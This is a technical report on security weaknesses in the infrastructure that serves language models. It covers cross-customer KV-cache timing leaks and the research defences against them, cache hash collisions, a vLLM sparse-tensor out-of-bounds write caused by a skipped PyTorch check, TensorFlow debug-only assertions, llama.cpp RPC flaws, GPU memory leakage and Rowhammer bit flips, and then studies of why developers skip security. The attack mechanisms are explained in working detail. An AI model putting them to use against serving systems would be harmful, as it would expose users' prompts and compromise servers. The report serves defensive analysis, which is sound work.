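Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers. The server loses only the reuse between customers, and how much that is depends on what people send. Chu and colleagues examined three collections of prompts. In one set of chat logs, users could reuse 25% of the cache from each other and 7% from themselves. In another, the figures were 9% and 31%, so separate caches would lose far less reuse.

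Chu and colleagues then compared separate caches with full sharing. With separate caches, the first token took 2.3 to 8.9% longer to arrive on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and 8.3 to 38.9% longer on the version with 70 billion. Recomputing a token takes more work on a larger model, so each token that can't be reused from the cache adds more delay.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) simulated 500 users sending public prompts and found that isolation raised the median time to first token by 44 to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model. Sun and Xiao found that account isolation kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing when customers mostly reused their own text, but only 80.2% when the reused text came from documents that several accounts shared. At 80.2%, a provider would need about 125 machines to do the work of 100 under full sharing.

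These figures can't be combined into one estimate of how much isolation reduces performance, because some measure delay, others measure capacity, and each team chose its own workload. All three teams were also presenting an alternative that reduces performance less, which gave them a reason to test cases where isolation reduces it a lot. Gu and colleagues, who had no alternative to promote, expected isolation to keep much of the benefit of reuse because different users rarely send long matching texts. That is probably true of strangers writing their own prompts, but less true of an application that puts the same instructions before every user's question and isolates those users from each other.

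### Sharing more while revealing less

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, shares only text that seems free of private information. Each new block of text stays private until it passes a series of checks, which run in the background. Pattern rules look for details such as phone numbers, a small language model checks for what the rules miss, and the main model classifies the doubtful cases. Blocks that pass are shared with all users. On a server with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, SafeKV removed up to 40.58% of the delay that isolation adds and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. It defeated more than 94% of probing attempts on average.

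SafeKV's weakness is its classifier. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description, because the code isn't public, and found that it missed about 3% of prompts with private content. One was "I pick up insulin weekly", which contains no name or number for a rule to catch. SafeKV also has a monitor that makes a block private again if its use looks suspicious, but Chu and colleagues say in one part of their paper that a high ratio of users to hits triggers it, and in another part that a low ratio does.

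KVGov, Addagada's design, gives each customer a secret salt, as vLLM already allows, but applies it only from the block where customers' prompts start to differ. The server can then reuse its work on an application's standard instructions for everyone, without judging the content. For 2,000 tokens of instructions and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates that the first token would arrive after 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With 1,500 tokens of instructions, it would keep about 63%.

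Addagada measured the leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation, and the 93% figure is an extrapolation. Addagada acknowledges that the simulation is built so that the attacks always fail once the salts differ. vLLM would also need a new setting for where the salt begins, and someone would have to choose that point correctly for every application.

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, records which customer created each block in the cache. When a second customer reuses someone's text, the server marks the last block they have in common. From then on, it lets other customers reuse text up to the mark but not beyond it. The team tested this mainly on one A100 running vLLM, with ten simulated users sending 100 requests each. Compared with isolation, CacheSolidarity allowed up to 70% more reuse and lowered latency by up to 30%.

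CacheSolidarity doesn't protect the first block of a prompt, or the first time another customer reuses a text. Pennas and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 4% of prompts with private content exposed. Their estimate assumes the attacker has to guess the private words with a language model, but the rival in the contract example already has the text. The rival can send it once and get the answer before the server has marked anything. Sun and Xiao make the same objection to any defence that learns from reuse, because it can't stop the first probe and one probe can be enough.

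Yan and Zhang's Mirage has the same gap in its default setting, but it protects well against repeated guessing. It leaves the cache shared and counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. The server answers the first at normal speed. It delays each later reply until the time it would have arrived after a cache miss, and the GPU does other work in the meantime. The server must delay the whole stream by the same amount, because holding back only the first token would release the next few in a burst that reveals the cache hit.

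Yan and Zhang tested three attacks on SGLang with three models. Mirage cut the success rate from as much as 92.4% to at most 0.4% and slowed ordinary public requests by no more than 1.5%. The attacks used up to 10,000 guesses to recover hidden text, so these figures don't cover an attacker trying to confirm a single document. An operator can have Mirage delay the first request too, but a legitimate user's first request involving a sensitive text then takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

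Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's system, is designed to cover that first request. It treats every request as separate unless the customer asks for sharing, but still lets the GPU reuse everyone's cached work. If a request benefits from someone else's text, the server holds the reply until it would have been ready without that benefit. This time is hard to work out when a service has several machines, because it sends a request to the one that already has the text, and without the hit the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy therefore predicts the delay on the machine that would otherwise have received the request. When Sun and Xiao used the actual machine's queue instead, their probes could detect hits again.

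With Isonomy, an attacker's estimated advantage over guessing was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 for unprotected sharing. In the contract example, the rival would be right at most 53.5% of the time, instead of up to 99%. In one comparison, Isonomy's faster mode kept 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing, while account isolation kept 94.5%. In another, Isonomy kept 97.7% and isolation kept 80.2%.

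Those throughput figures come from two machines, each with one NVIDIA L40S GPU and a model of 8 billion parameters. The timing probes ran on up to eight machines. The longest texts had so few probes that noise alone could produce an upper bound of about 0.2, so the probes might have missed a small leak. The design also assumes that customers can't detect each other's workload. Sun and Xiao checked this on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services and found no sign that a customer could use one request to tell whether another was long or short.

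Isonomy saves the provider capacity but does not shorten the customer's wait. Requests that reused another user's text got their first token 0.28 seconds later at the median than with unprotected sharing. This delay matters little to a provider that shares the cache mainly to use fewer machines, but more to one that promises fast replies. For an operator running vLLM today, the salt is the practical choice because it only requires configuration, while the other defences are research systems.

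### Leaks in the reply itself

Cache isolation does not stop information from leaking while the reply is being sent. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The more drafted tokens are correct, the more arrive together. The gaps between packets therefore depend partly on how predictable the text is, and someone watching an encrypted connection can measure them. Gu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and others, that used such delays to extract information about replies. Carlini and Nasr proposed making response times constant, but Pennas and colleagues object that this slows replies for every user.

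Packet sizes can also reveal text, because encryption hides a message's content but not its length. If a server sends each token in its own packet, the packet's size shows roughly how many characters the token has. Weiss and others (2024), cited by Gu and colleagues, partly reconstructed encrypted replies from these lengths. A server can pad packets to a common size, which uses more bandwidth, or send several tokens at once, which makes the stream slightly less immediate.

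### When the cache returns the wrong entry

Unlike a timing leak, a faulty lookup can change a user's answer. To find a stored block quickly, a server usually computes a hash, a short number that stands for the block's contents. If two different texts have the same hash (a collision), the server may load the wrong block and continue from keys and values that belong to a different prompt.

Early versions of vLLM used Python's built-in `hash()` function, which is fast but not designed to resist deliberate collisions. Python 3.12 made collisions easier to create because it gave `None`, one of the values vLLM hashed, a predictable hash. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, someone who knew which prompts were in use could fill the cache with a colliding prompt and interfere with later answers. vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.7.2.

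The fix evidently kept `hash()`, because a developer later proposed replacing it with SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody has found a practical way to produce collisions. In the forum thread *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, the developer wrote that "performance is key" and compared the speed of the two. Hashing 50,000 tokens on an Apple M2 took 0.83 milliseconds with `hash()` and 3.64 with SHA-256. On an Intel server processor, it took 1.53 and 7.78 milliseconds. At the speed of Addagada's test, prefill for 50,000 tokens would take at least 3.5 seconds, so switching to SHA-256 would add less than 0.2% to that time.

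The developers were clearly concerned about speed when they discussed replacing `hash()`. It is less certain that they originally chose it for speed, since the NVD entry doesn't include a reason and a built-in function is also the easiest to use.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, needed only about 30 minutes on two processor cores to find a hash collision that worked against vLLM every time. They also listed fast, non-cryptographic hashes in LMDeploy, ByteDance's AIBrix, Alibaba's rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI. SGLang avoids the problem for text by comparing the tokens themselves. vLLM and AIBrix have since adopted defences the team proposed.

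A strong hash doesn't help if the developer leaves something out of its input. For pictures, vLLM already used BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash, but applied it only to the raw pixel values. Wu and colleagues showed that two pictures got the same hash if they had the same sequence of pixels but different dimensions, or the same colour numbers but different palettes. The server needs to hash everything that affects how the picture looks.

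LMCache, the cache software with the code execution flaw, could also mistake one picture for another. vLLM represents every picture in a prompt by the same placeholder tokens. LMCache originally compared only the tokens, so two different pictures with the same accompanying text matched. In a post about the repair, LMCache (2025) warned that this could expose one user's cached pictures to others. The repair replaced the placeholders with a number derived from the picture's hash, but kept only 16 bits.

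Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, which sounds like plenty. The chance that *n* pictures all have different values is

(1 − 1/65,536) × (1 − 2/65,536) × … × (1 − (*n* − 1)/65,536) ≈ e^(−*n*²/131,072).

This falls to one half when *n*² equals 131,072 × ln 2, or about 90,850, so *n* is about 301. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pictures, which is also why a shared birthday is more likely than not in a group of only 23 people. With 100 pictures the chance of a collision is about 7%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.9%.

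Those figures are for any two pictures in the cache. If the cache already holds 300, the next picture has about a 1 in 220 chance of matching the wrong one. If the cache stayed that size, about 46 of the next 10,000 pictures would match the wrong one. The text before the picture must also match, which is normal in an application that gives the same instructions for every picture.

LMCache described the 16-bit step as a "cheap Torch slice" that needed no special path through the existing code. The stated reasons were speed and convenience, so this was only partly a performance workaround. Developers could have kept the existing path and most of the speed by spreading a longer hash across several placeholder positions. A picture takes up hundreds or thousands of these positions, and eight of them, at 16 bits each, can hold a 128-bit hash. It would then take about 2 × 10¹⁹ pictures to reach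 an even chance of a collision.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of only 3.6 and describes it as a local attack that is difficult to carry out. The entry, last updated in July 2026, covers versions up to 0.4.6 and lists no fix. Its score is for a deliberate attack, but the collisions in the birthday calculation need no attacker. The score also includes no loss of confidentiality, which seems too lenient because an answer based on someone else's picture may well describe that picture.

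Semantic caches increase the risk by returning a whole stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that this design necessarily gives up resistance to collisions, because the cache is useful only if similar questions match. In tests on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, Wu and colleagues got the cache to return planted answers 75% of the time. Addagada notes that salting with a different secret for each customer doesn't separate customers here, because their questions remain similar. The operator has to keep a separate index for each customer.

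A much simpler caching fault, unrelated to the model, exposed ChatGPT users' data in March 2023. OpenAI took the service offline on 20 March after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's account, published four days later, its servers kept user information in Redis, a fast in-memory store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. Requests shared a pool of connections to Redis. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, a bug in the redis-py library left the reply in the connection, where the next request could receive it. A server change on the morning of 20 March had sharply increased cancellations. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI then added a check that cached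 data belongs to the user requesting it.

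## What happens when safety checks are switched off to save time?

A wrong cache entry gives a user a bad answer but leaves the server running, while a write to the wrong place in memory can crash the program or let an attacker run code. Developers guard against such writes with bounds checks and similar tests, which take time on every request even though almost every request is harmless. PyTorch's developers dropped one of these tests to save time, which caused a serious flaw in vLLM.

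### How a false position becomes a write outside memory

A tensor is an array of numbers. PyTorch normally stores every entry, which makes the tensor "dense". A sparse tensor holds only the non-zero entries and their positions, which saves memory if most of the array is zero.

Take an array with 3 rows and 4 columns, counted from 0. It has a 5 in row 0, column 1, a 7 in row 2, column 3, and zeros everywhere else. The dense version holds twelve numbers, and the sparse version holds two entries:

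(0, 1) → 5
(2, 3) → 7

To make the array dense, a program reserves twelve slots, numbered 0 to 11, and fills them with zeros. It then puts each value in slot

row × 4 + column.

The 5 goes into slot 1 and the 7 into slot 11, the last one. Suppose the sender claims that the 7 belongs in row 5, column 2. The formula gives slot 22, which doesn't exist. Without a check, the program writes the 7 there anyway, over whatever that memory holds. A negative row can place the value in memory before the start of the array. The sender chooses both the position and the value, so they have some control over what gets overwritten and with what. If they can change an address that the program will later jump to, they may be able to run their own code.

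Validation compares every position with the array's declared shape and rejects row 5 because the last row is row 2. It also rejects row 0, column 6, which would land in slot 6. That slot is inside the array but belongs to row 1.

vLLM lets clients send prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model would otherwise compute from the prompt's tokens. The server read them with PyTorch's `torch.load()` function and converted them to dense form without validating the positions. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a malicious tensor could crash versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1, and could potentially lead to code execution.

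Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the vulnerable path as unauthenticated, but its severity score of 8.8 is for an attacker who already has some privileges. For an attacker with none, the score would be 9.8. Either score can be correct, depending on whether the server uses vLLM's optional API key.

The ShadowMQ fixes would not have helped here. vLLM's code calls `torch.load()` with a setting that restricts it to plain data, so a pickle can't run code. The malicious tensor contains only numbers. A developer who had learned only to avoid unpickling untrusted data could reasonably have thought this line was safe.

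### Which version of PyTorch dropped the check?

vLLM's maintainers gave two different answers. Their first advisory, reproduced in OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), blames a change in PyTorch 2.8.0. Their second, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, dates the change to about version 2.0 and explains that PyTorch disables the validation "for performance reasons". PyTorch's own records show that there were two checks, and each advisory describes one of them.

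*Add check-sparse-tensor-invariants flag to Context* made a PyTorch check optional. The check runs when a program constructs a sparse tensor, and the documentation for version 2.2 already lists it as off by default. Speed may not have been the only reason, since the developer noted in an earlier attempt at the same change that turning the check on by default made thousands of PyTorch's own tests fail. The developer later marked that passage as outdated.

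The other check ran when a program loaded a sparse tensor from a file or a message. In older PyTorch code, `torch.load()` first rebuilt all the sparse tensors without checking them, then validated them all before returning. This protected programs that loaded tensors from untrusted sources, even though the constructor's check was off. A developer's comment describes the validation for some formats as "an expensive traversal" that may also involve moving data between devices.

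PyTorch's developers removed this protection in version 2.8.0. The release notes list the change under "Performance", as skipping validation when loading sparse tensors from external storage, so it was clearly a performance workaround. The first advisory therefore has the right version for vLLM's flaw, because vLLM received its tensors through `torch.load()`. The second advisory is also right that the constructor's check had been off for much longer.

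vLLM's developers had a different aim. They added the conversion to dense form as a compatibility fix, so that the server would accept sparse embeddings. A review of that change called it "a solid contribution" and found only a minor problem, in a test that could fail for valid inputs. The danger came from combining the two projects' decisions. Skipping validation is reasonable for a researcher who loads their own files, but vLLM was loading files from strangers.

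PyTorch's release notes don't include a figure for the time saved, but a rough estimate is possible for vLLM. Suppose a client sends embeddings for 1,000 tokens, each with 4,096 numbers, in the sparse format even though no entry is zero. The check then covers two 8-byte coordinates for each of about 4.1 million entries, or 66 MB, which takes 6.6 milliseconds at 10 GB per second. Prefill for 1,000 tokens took about 72 milliseconds at the speed of Addagada's test, so the check would add roughly 9% in this unfavourable case. A tensor that is mostly zeros has far fewer positions to check, and requests that contain ordinary text need no check.

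### Three attempts at a repair

In version 0.11.1, vLLM's developers turned prompt embeddings off by default. This secure default protected every operator who didn't need the feature. But the code behind the setting still didn't validate anything, so any operator who turned the feature on was exposed to the flaw.

The maintainers acknowledged this in their second advisory. The remaining flaw is now CVE-2026-56340, and NVD lists versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0 as affected. NVD's analysts scored it 7.5, counting only the loss of availability, while Corgea's copy of the advisory shows 8.8. The difference depends on whether the score counts code execution, which the records describe as possible.

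The next repair dealt with the cause. vLLM's developers wrapped the call to `torch.load()` in a PyTorch tool that turns validation on and afterwards restores the previous setting. This works if the server loads one tensor at a time. The setting applies to the whole process, however, and vLLM loads several tensors at once:

1. Load A finds validation off, remembers that, and turns it on.
2. Load B starts and finds validation already on.
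3. Load A finishes and restores the setting it remembered, which is off.
4. Load B is still running, and PyTorch no longer validates its tensor.

An attacker could cause this overlap by putting several embeddings into one chat request. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* lists versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0 as vulnerable, again only with prompt embeddings enabled. NixOS's *vLLM* gives a severity of 6.3. The developers added a lock, so one load must finish before another can change the setting. Embedding requests may now have to wait for each other, which they wouldn't need to do if each call could turn on validation only for itself.

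A sparse tensor with correct positions can still be unsafe to convert. It declares its own shape, and the dense version needs memory for every entry in that shape. vLLM's developers give the example of a 2.6 KB message that declares 30,000 rows and 30,000 columns. At 4 bytes per number, the dense array takes 3.4 GiB. The positions are valid, so validation accepts the message. vLLM now calculates the dense size first and refuses anything over a limit. It also adds up the unpacked sizes in a compressed file before loading it, because a few megabytes of compressed zeros can expand to many gigabytes. Checking these limits takes almost no time, since the server only reads the declared sizes.

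PyTorch still leaves the sparse tensor constructor's check off by default. The version 2.14 documentation for *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* explains how to turn it on for a whole process, a block of code or a single constructor call. So every project that accepts sparse tensors from strangers has to know about the problem and solve it separately. Under CISA's standard, PyTorch would run the check by default, and people who load their own files could turn it off.

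### Checks that exist only in debug builds

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, had flaws in which a safety check was in the source code but missing from the program people installed. C++ developers use assertions to stop a program when a condition that should always be true is false. A debug assertion, written as `DCHECK` in TensorFlow, works only in the version that developers use for testing. The compiler leaves it out of the release version, so it adds no running time there.

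This is a sensible way to catch a programmer's own mistakes. But if the condition depends on outside data, the check runs during testing, when inputs are mostly harmless, but not once attackers can reach the program.

TensorFlow's maintainers disclosed two examples in September 2020, both in TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices. In CVE-2020-15207, the code converted negative axis numbers into positive ones by adding the number of axes. For a tensor with three axes, −1, which Python programmers write for the last axis, becomes 2. But if a model file contains −5, the result is −2, which isn't a valid axis. Only a debug assertion checked the result, and release builds omit those assertions, so the release build used the negative index and accessed memory outside the array.

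In CVE-2020-15208, an operation needed two tensors to have the same size along one dimension. A function checked this with a debug assertion, then returned the first tensor's size. The release build omitted the assertion, so if the first tensor had 1,000 entries and the second had 10, the operation treated both as having 1,000 and could read or write 990 entries past the end of the second.

The time saved was tiny. Each missing check needs one or two comparisons per operation, and a processor can do a comparison in about a nanosecond, so a model with 10,000 operations would need an estimated 20 microseconds for all of them. The advisories include no measurements and don't give speed as the reason the checks were missing. Debug assertions exist largely to avoid slowing down released programs, but a developer may also type `DCHECK` out of habit, so these flaws are weaker examples of a performance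 workaround than PyTorch's.

The second flaw is an example of a wider problem, in which each field in a model file is valid but the fields don't fit together. *AI Security at Scale*, by Keys and Yuen, reports this pattern in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorFlow Lite and other tools. In GPTQModel, software for compressing models, Keys and Yuen traced values from a model file to a read outside the intended GPU memory. Checking each field separately will miss such errors. The check has to compare the fields with each other, and it has to run in the release build.

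### A skipped check without a speed motive

llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware, had a similar flaw that nobody has linked to speed. The program includes an optional RPC server, which lets several machines share the work of running a model. Clients tell the server where to put tensors in its memory, and the server has to check that each location is inside a region reserved for that purpose.

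The server skipped this check if a tensor had no elements. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) explains that an attacker could name an empty tensor as the destination of a copy and give it an address below the start of the reserved region. Another command revealed where the region started. The attacker could then crash the server or run code on it, without logging in.

The exception probably seemed harmless because an empty tensor takes up no memory, so it can't extend past the end of anything. But copying zero elements would have written nothing, so the amount copied presumably depended on the source tensor. That would mean the server skipped the check because one tensor was empty, then copied data from another that was not.

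*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck disclosed the llama.cpp flaw on 26 November, two days after the developers released the repaired build, b12658. Builds from b11450 up to the repair were vulnerable, but only on machines running the RPC server. Faisal gives a severity score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup gives 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. No one had reported any attacks.

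None of these accounts gives speed as the reason for the exception. Checking an empty tensor takes the same few comparisons as checking any other, and a model has few empty tensors, so skipping them would save little time. The exception was more likely a special case that somebody hadn't thought through.

The same component had a similar flaw earlier in the year. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes how the server skipped all bounds validation if a tensor's buffer field was 0, which let an attacker read and write the server's memory. The developers fixed that in build b8492, well before the builds with the newer flaw. Both times, the client supplied the value that determined whether the server checked the client's data. A reviewer can look for that pattern without knowing the developer's motive.

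llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. The warning is honest, but it leaves operators responsible for protecting the server. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which don't automatically catch memory errors that the developers' own checks miss.

### Memory that the GPU doesn't clear

Some protections are the chip maker's responsibility, so an application developer may not know they are missing. A GPU contains many small processing units, each with a small amount of fast "local memory" that programs use as scratch space. If nothing clears this memory when one program finishes, the next program to use the same unit can read the data left behind.

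*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a program on GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination could read data that another program had left in local memory. The attacking program read local memory without first writing anything to it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, it could collect about 5.5 MB per run, essentially all the local memory on the chip, which has 84 units with 64 KiB each.

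They used this to read the answers of a chatbot running on the same GPU. To choose each token, a language model multiplies a list of numbers by the weights of its final layer. The attacking program recovered that list from local memory. If the victim uses a public model, the attacker already has the weights and can repeat the multiplication to find the token. With a 7-billion-parameter model running in llama.cpp, about 181 MB leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy.

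The attacker has to run a program on the victim's GPU, so this is mainly a danger on shared machines and on devices that run apps from several developers. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't carry out the attack.

Clearing the memory should take very little time. If each unit can write 128 bytes per clock cycle, it needs 512 cycles to overwrite 64 KiB, or about a quarter of a microsecond at 2 GHz. All the units can do this at once, so a model that runs 500 small GPU programs per token would spend about 0.13 milliseconds per token clearing memory. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, that is less than 1% of the time. This estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it leaves out the time needed to start the clearing.

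Clearing memory between programs isn't enough if two customers' programs run at the same time. AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory and also stops different processes from running on the GPU in parallel. Preventing parallel use could reduce performance much more than clearing memory, because one customer's program can no longer use the parts of the chip that another leaves idle.

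It is uncertain whether the makers left the memory uncleared for speed. They may have assumed one user would control the whole GPU, as when someone plays a game. Sorensen and Khlaaf didn't find the leak on the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm GPUs they tested, which suggests a maker can prevent it and still sell a fast chip.

### Error correction turned off for speed and capacity

The best measurements concern error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can detect and repair a changed bit. Some NVIDIA workstation GPUs support ECC but leave it off by default. They have no separate memory chips for the extra bits, so the bits take up ordinary memory, which leaves less space for models. Reading and writing the extra bits also takes time.

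Bits can change by accident, but an attacker can also change them deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The program never accesses those neighbouring rows directly, so ordinary access controls don't stop the attack. Researchers had known of such attacks on computers' main memory since 2014.

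Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer attacks to an NVIDIA GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). They worked out how an RTX A6000 arranges its memory, used many threads to access rows quickly enough, and timed the accesses to get past the memory's built-in defence. With error correction (ECC) off, they produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks they tested.

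Flipping a single bit can ruin a model. A weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its digits. If the weight is 0.5, its exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and its value is 2^(14 − 15). If an attacker flips the first of those bits, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15), or 32,768. It is now 65,536 times too large and can overwhelm everything else in its layer. In the team's tests on image recognition models, a single flip cut accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

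Turning on ECC stopped these attacks because it corrects any single flipped bit in a protected block. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 10% for machine learning inference on the A6000 and a 6.25% loss of memory, which is 3 GB on a 48 GB card. The KV cache for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B works out to 131,072 bytes per token (32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, 2 bytes per number), so the lost memory could have held about 23,000 tokens. A provider that needs 100 such cards might need around 110 with ECC on.

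This is a much larger sacrifice than a few comparisons in TensorFlow, and whether it is worthwhile depends on who can run programs on the GPU, because the attacker's code must share the GPU with the victim's model. A company that runs only its own software on its own GPU has little reason to fear Rowhammer, though it may still want ECC to catch accidental errors. A cloud provider that divides one GPU among customers has a strong reason to enable ECC. NVIDIA responded to *GPUHammer* by advising customers to enable it, which again leaves the decision to the operator.

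The results also don't apply to every GPU. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. This is weak evidence that these two GPUs are safe, since an attack pattern tuned for one memory design may not work on another.

*GPUBreach* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case for ECC. The team used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may access. The attacking program could then read and change other programs' data on the GPU, and the team combined this with flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole computer. An operator who had left ECC off because a damaged model seemed an acceptable risk would have to reconsider. However, ECC can reliably correct only one flipped bit in a block and detect two, and many consumer cards don't offer it at all.

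## Why do capable developers take these shortcuts?

An operator who runs a GPU without error correction may never have heard of Rowhammer, or may know about it but be thinking only about fitting a larger model into memory. Another may have weighed the risk and decided the extra memory was worth it. Or the machine may have been safe when only one team used it, and become vulnerable when a colleague opened it to outside customers. A course on Rowhammer would help the operator who had never heard of it, but probably not the one who accepted the risk.

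The same four explanations could apply to developers of AI software, but most of the experiments on these explanations come from outside AI and use ordinary tasks such as storing passwords. They therefore provide less direct evidence about people who write inference servers than about programmers in general.

### They did not know the risk

*Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 programs from a secure-programming contest. Teams had just under two weeks to build a tamper-proof log, a link between a bank and a cash machine, or a shared database. They earned points for speed and features, then lost points if rival teams broke their programs. Participants averaged 8.9 years of development experience, and about three quarters of the teams entered as the final stage of an online course on software security and cryptography.

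The researchers found 182 vulnerabilities. In 72 of them, the team hadn't attempted a necessary protection. In 71, the team had tried but misunderstood how the protection worked. Only the remaining 39 were slips by teams that had taken the right approach.

Teams mostly missed the less obvious protections. Nearly all encrypted their data where the task called for it, but 23 teams added nothing to detect tampering. One team authenticated each log entry separately, so an attacker could still delete or reorder entries. LMCache's developers made a similar mistake when they used pickle inside an otherwise safe message format.

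This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because Votipka and colleagues inferred the causes from the code, and a missing protection looks the same whether the developer had never heard of it or had forgotten about it. The researchers also checked the course's lecture slides, which covered every protection the contest required. Even so, 55% of the teams from the course left out at least one of the less obvious ones. Presumably some of these developers had come across the protection but didn't see that their own program needed it.

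A survey led by a Siemens researcher found a similar gap. For *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (2021), Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues asked 194 industrial developers about three serious weaknesses common in their programming language. In 71% of the answers, developers said they knew of the weakness, but in only 49% did they say they could recognise it in code, and in 50% that they knew how to avoid it. People tend to overrate their own skills, so the true figures are probably lower.

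Machine learning practitioners may start with less security knowledge than other programmers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats major*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found that, besides lacking knowledge, practitioners struggled to judge how likely an attack was and worked for organisations that favoured other goals. Both studies are about attacks on the models themselves, such as fooling a model or extracting its training data. The people who write inference servers are often systems programmers, who may know more about ordinary software flaws.

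### They knew but were not thinking about security

Password storage is a good test of attention to security because many programmers have heard of the solution. A website should store a hash of each password, computed with a random salt and a deliberately slow function, so that someone who steals the database can't easily recover the passwords.

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely, and told the others that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 12 used at least basic protection. None of the other 20 did, and only two tried.

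The researchers then asked the uninstructed students why. Eight hadn't known that hashing and salting mattered, and two wrongly believed their passwords were already safe. Another eight said they had put functionality first, had thought security wasn't part of the task, or had known it was needed, without explaining why they left it out. By their own account, ignorance and inattention were about equally common. Some students may have overstated their knowledge out of embarrassment or pleaded ignorance to avoid explaining themselves.

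Many students also said they would have taken more care for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelancers for what looked like an ordinary job. They excluded one freelancer, who had suspected a study, from the main comparison. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers given a security instruction stored passwords securely, compared with 4 of the 21 without one.

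The researchers' follow-up requests help to separate inattention from ignorance. If a freelancer submitted code that stored readable passwords, the researchers sent a chat message asking for secure storage. This single message led 12 of the 18 freelancers who received it to add hashing, but only four of the 12 used a method suited to passwords. The other eight used fast, general-purpose hashes, which let an attacker test guesses quickly. Of the six who didn't use hashing, three used reversible encryption and three used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and needs no key to undo.

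Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that developers employed by companies did better than students and freelancers, but that the security instruction still made a difference to the company developers. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 80 freelancers and told some of them to use an AI assistant. Telling the freelancers to store passwords securely significantly improved their code, and telling them to use AI as well didn't reduce the benefit.

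A less specific prompt seems to have less effect. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers asked to write a specification stored passwords only slightly more securely than the others. Given the reported effect, a developer picked at random from the specification group would outscore one picked at random from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the request made no difference.

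Reviewers can miss flaws for the same reasons as the people who write the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages staff holidays. Eighty of them reviewed a version that allowed SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text from a user can alter a database command. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again.

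| | SQL injection | Missing range check |
|---|---|---|
| Found before the warning | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Going by the percentages, reviewers were about three times as likely to find SQL injection at first. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely, but seven is the odds ratio.

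The warning helped nearly half of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection, so many of them evidently knew what to look for. It helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the range check. These figures may overstate the warning's effect, because the second review also gave people more time. The missing range check is much closer to the flaws in AI software, such as the negative axis number in TensorFlow Lite and the false positions in vLLM's sparse tensors. Reviewers told only to "think about security" would probably not have caught many of those.

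### They knew and accepted the trade

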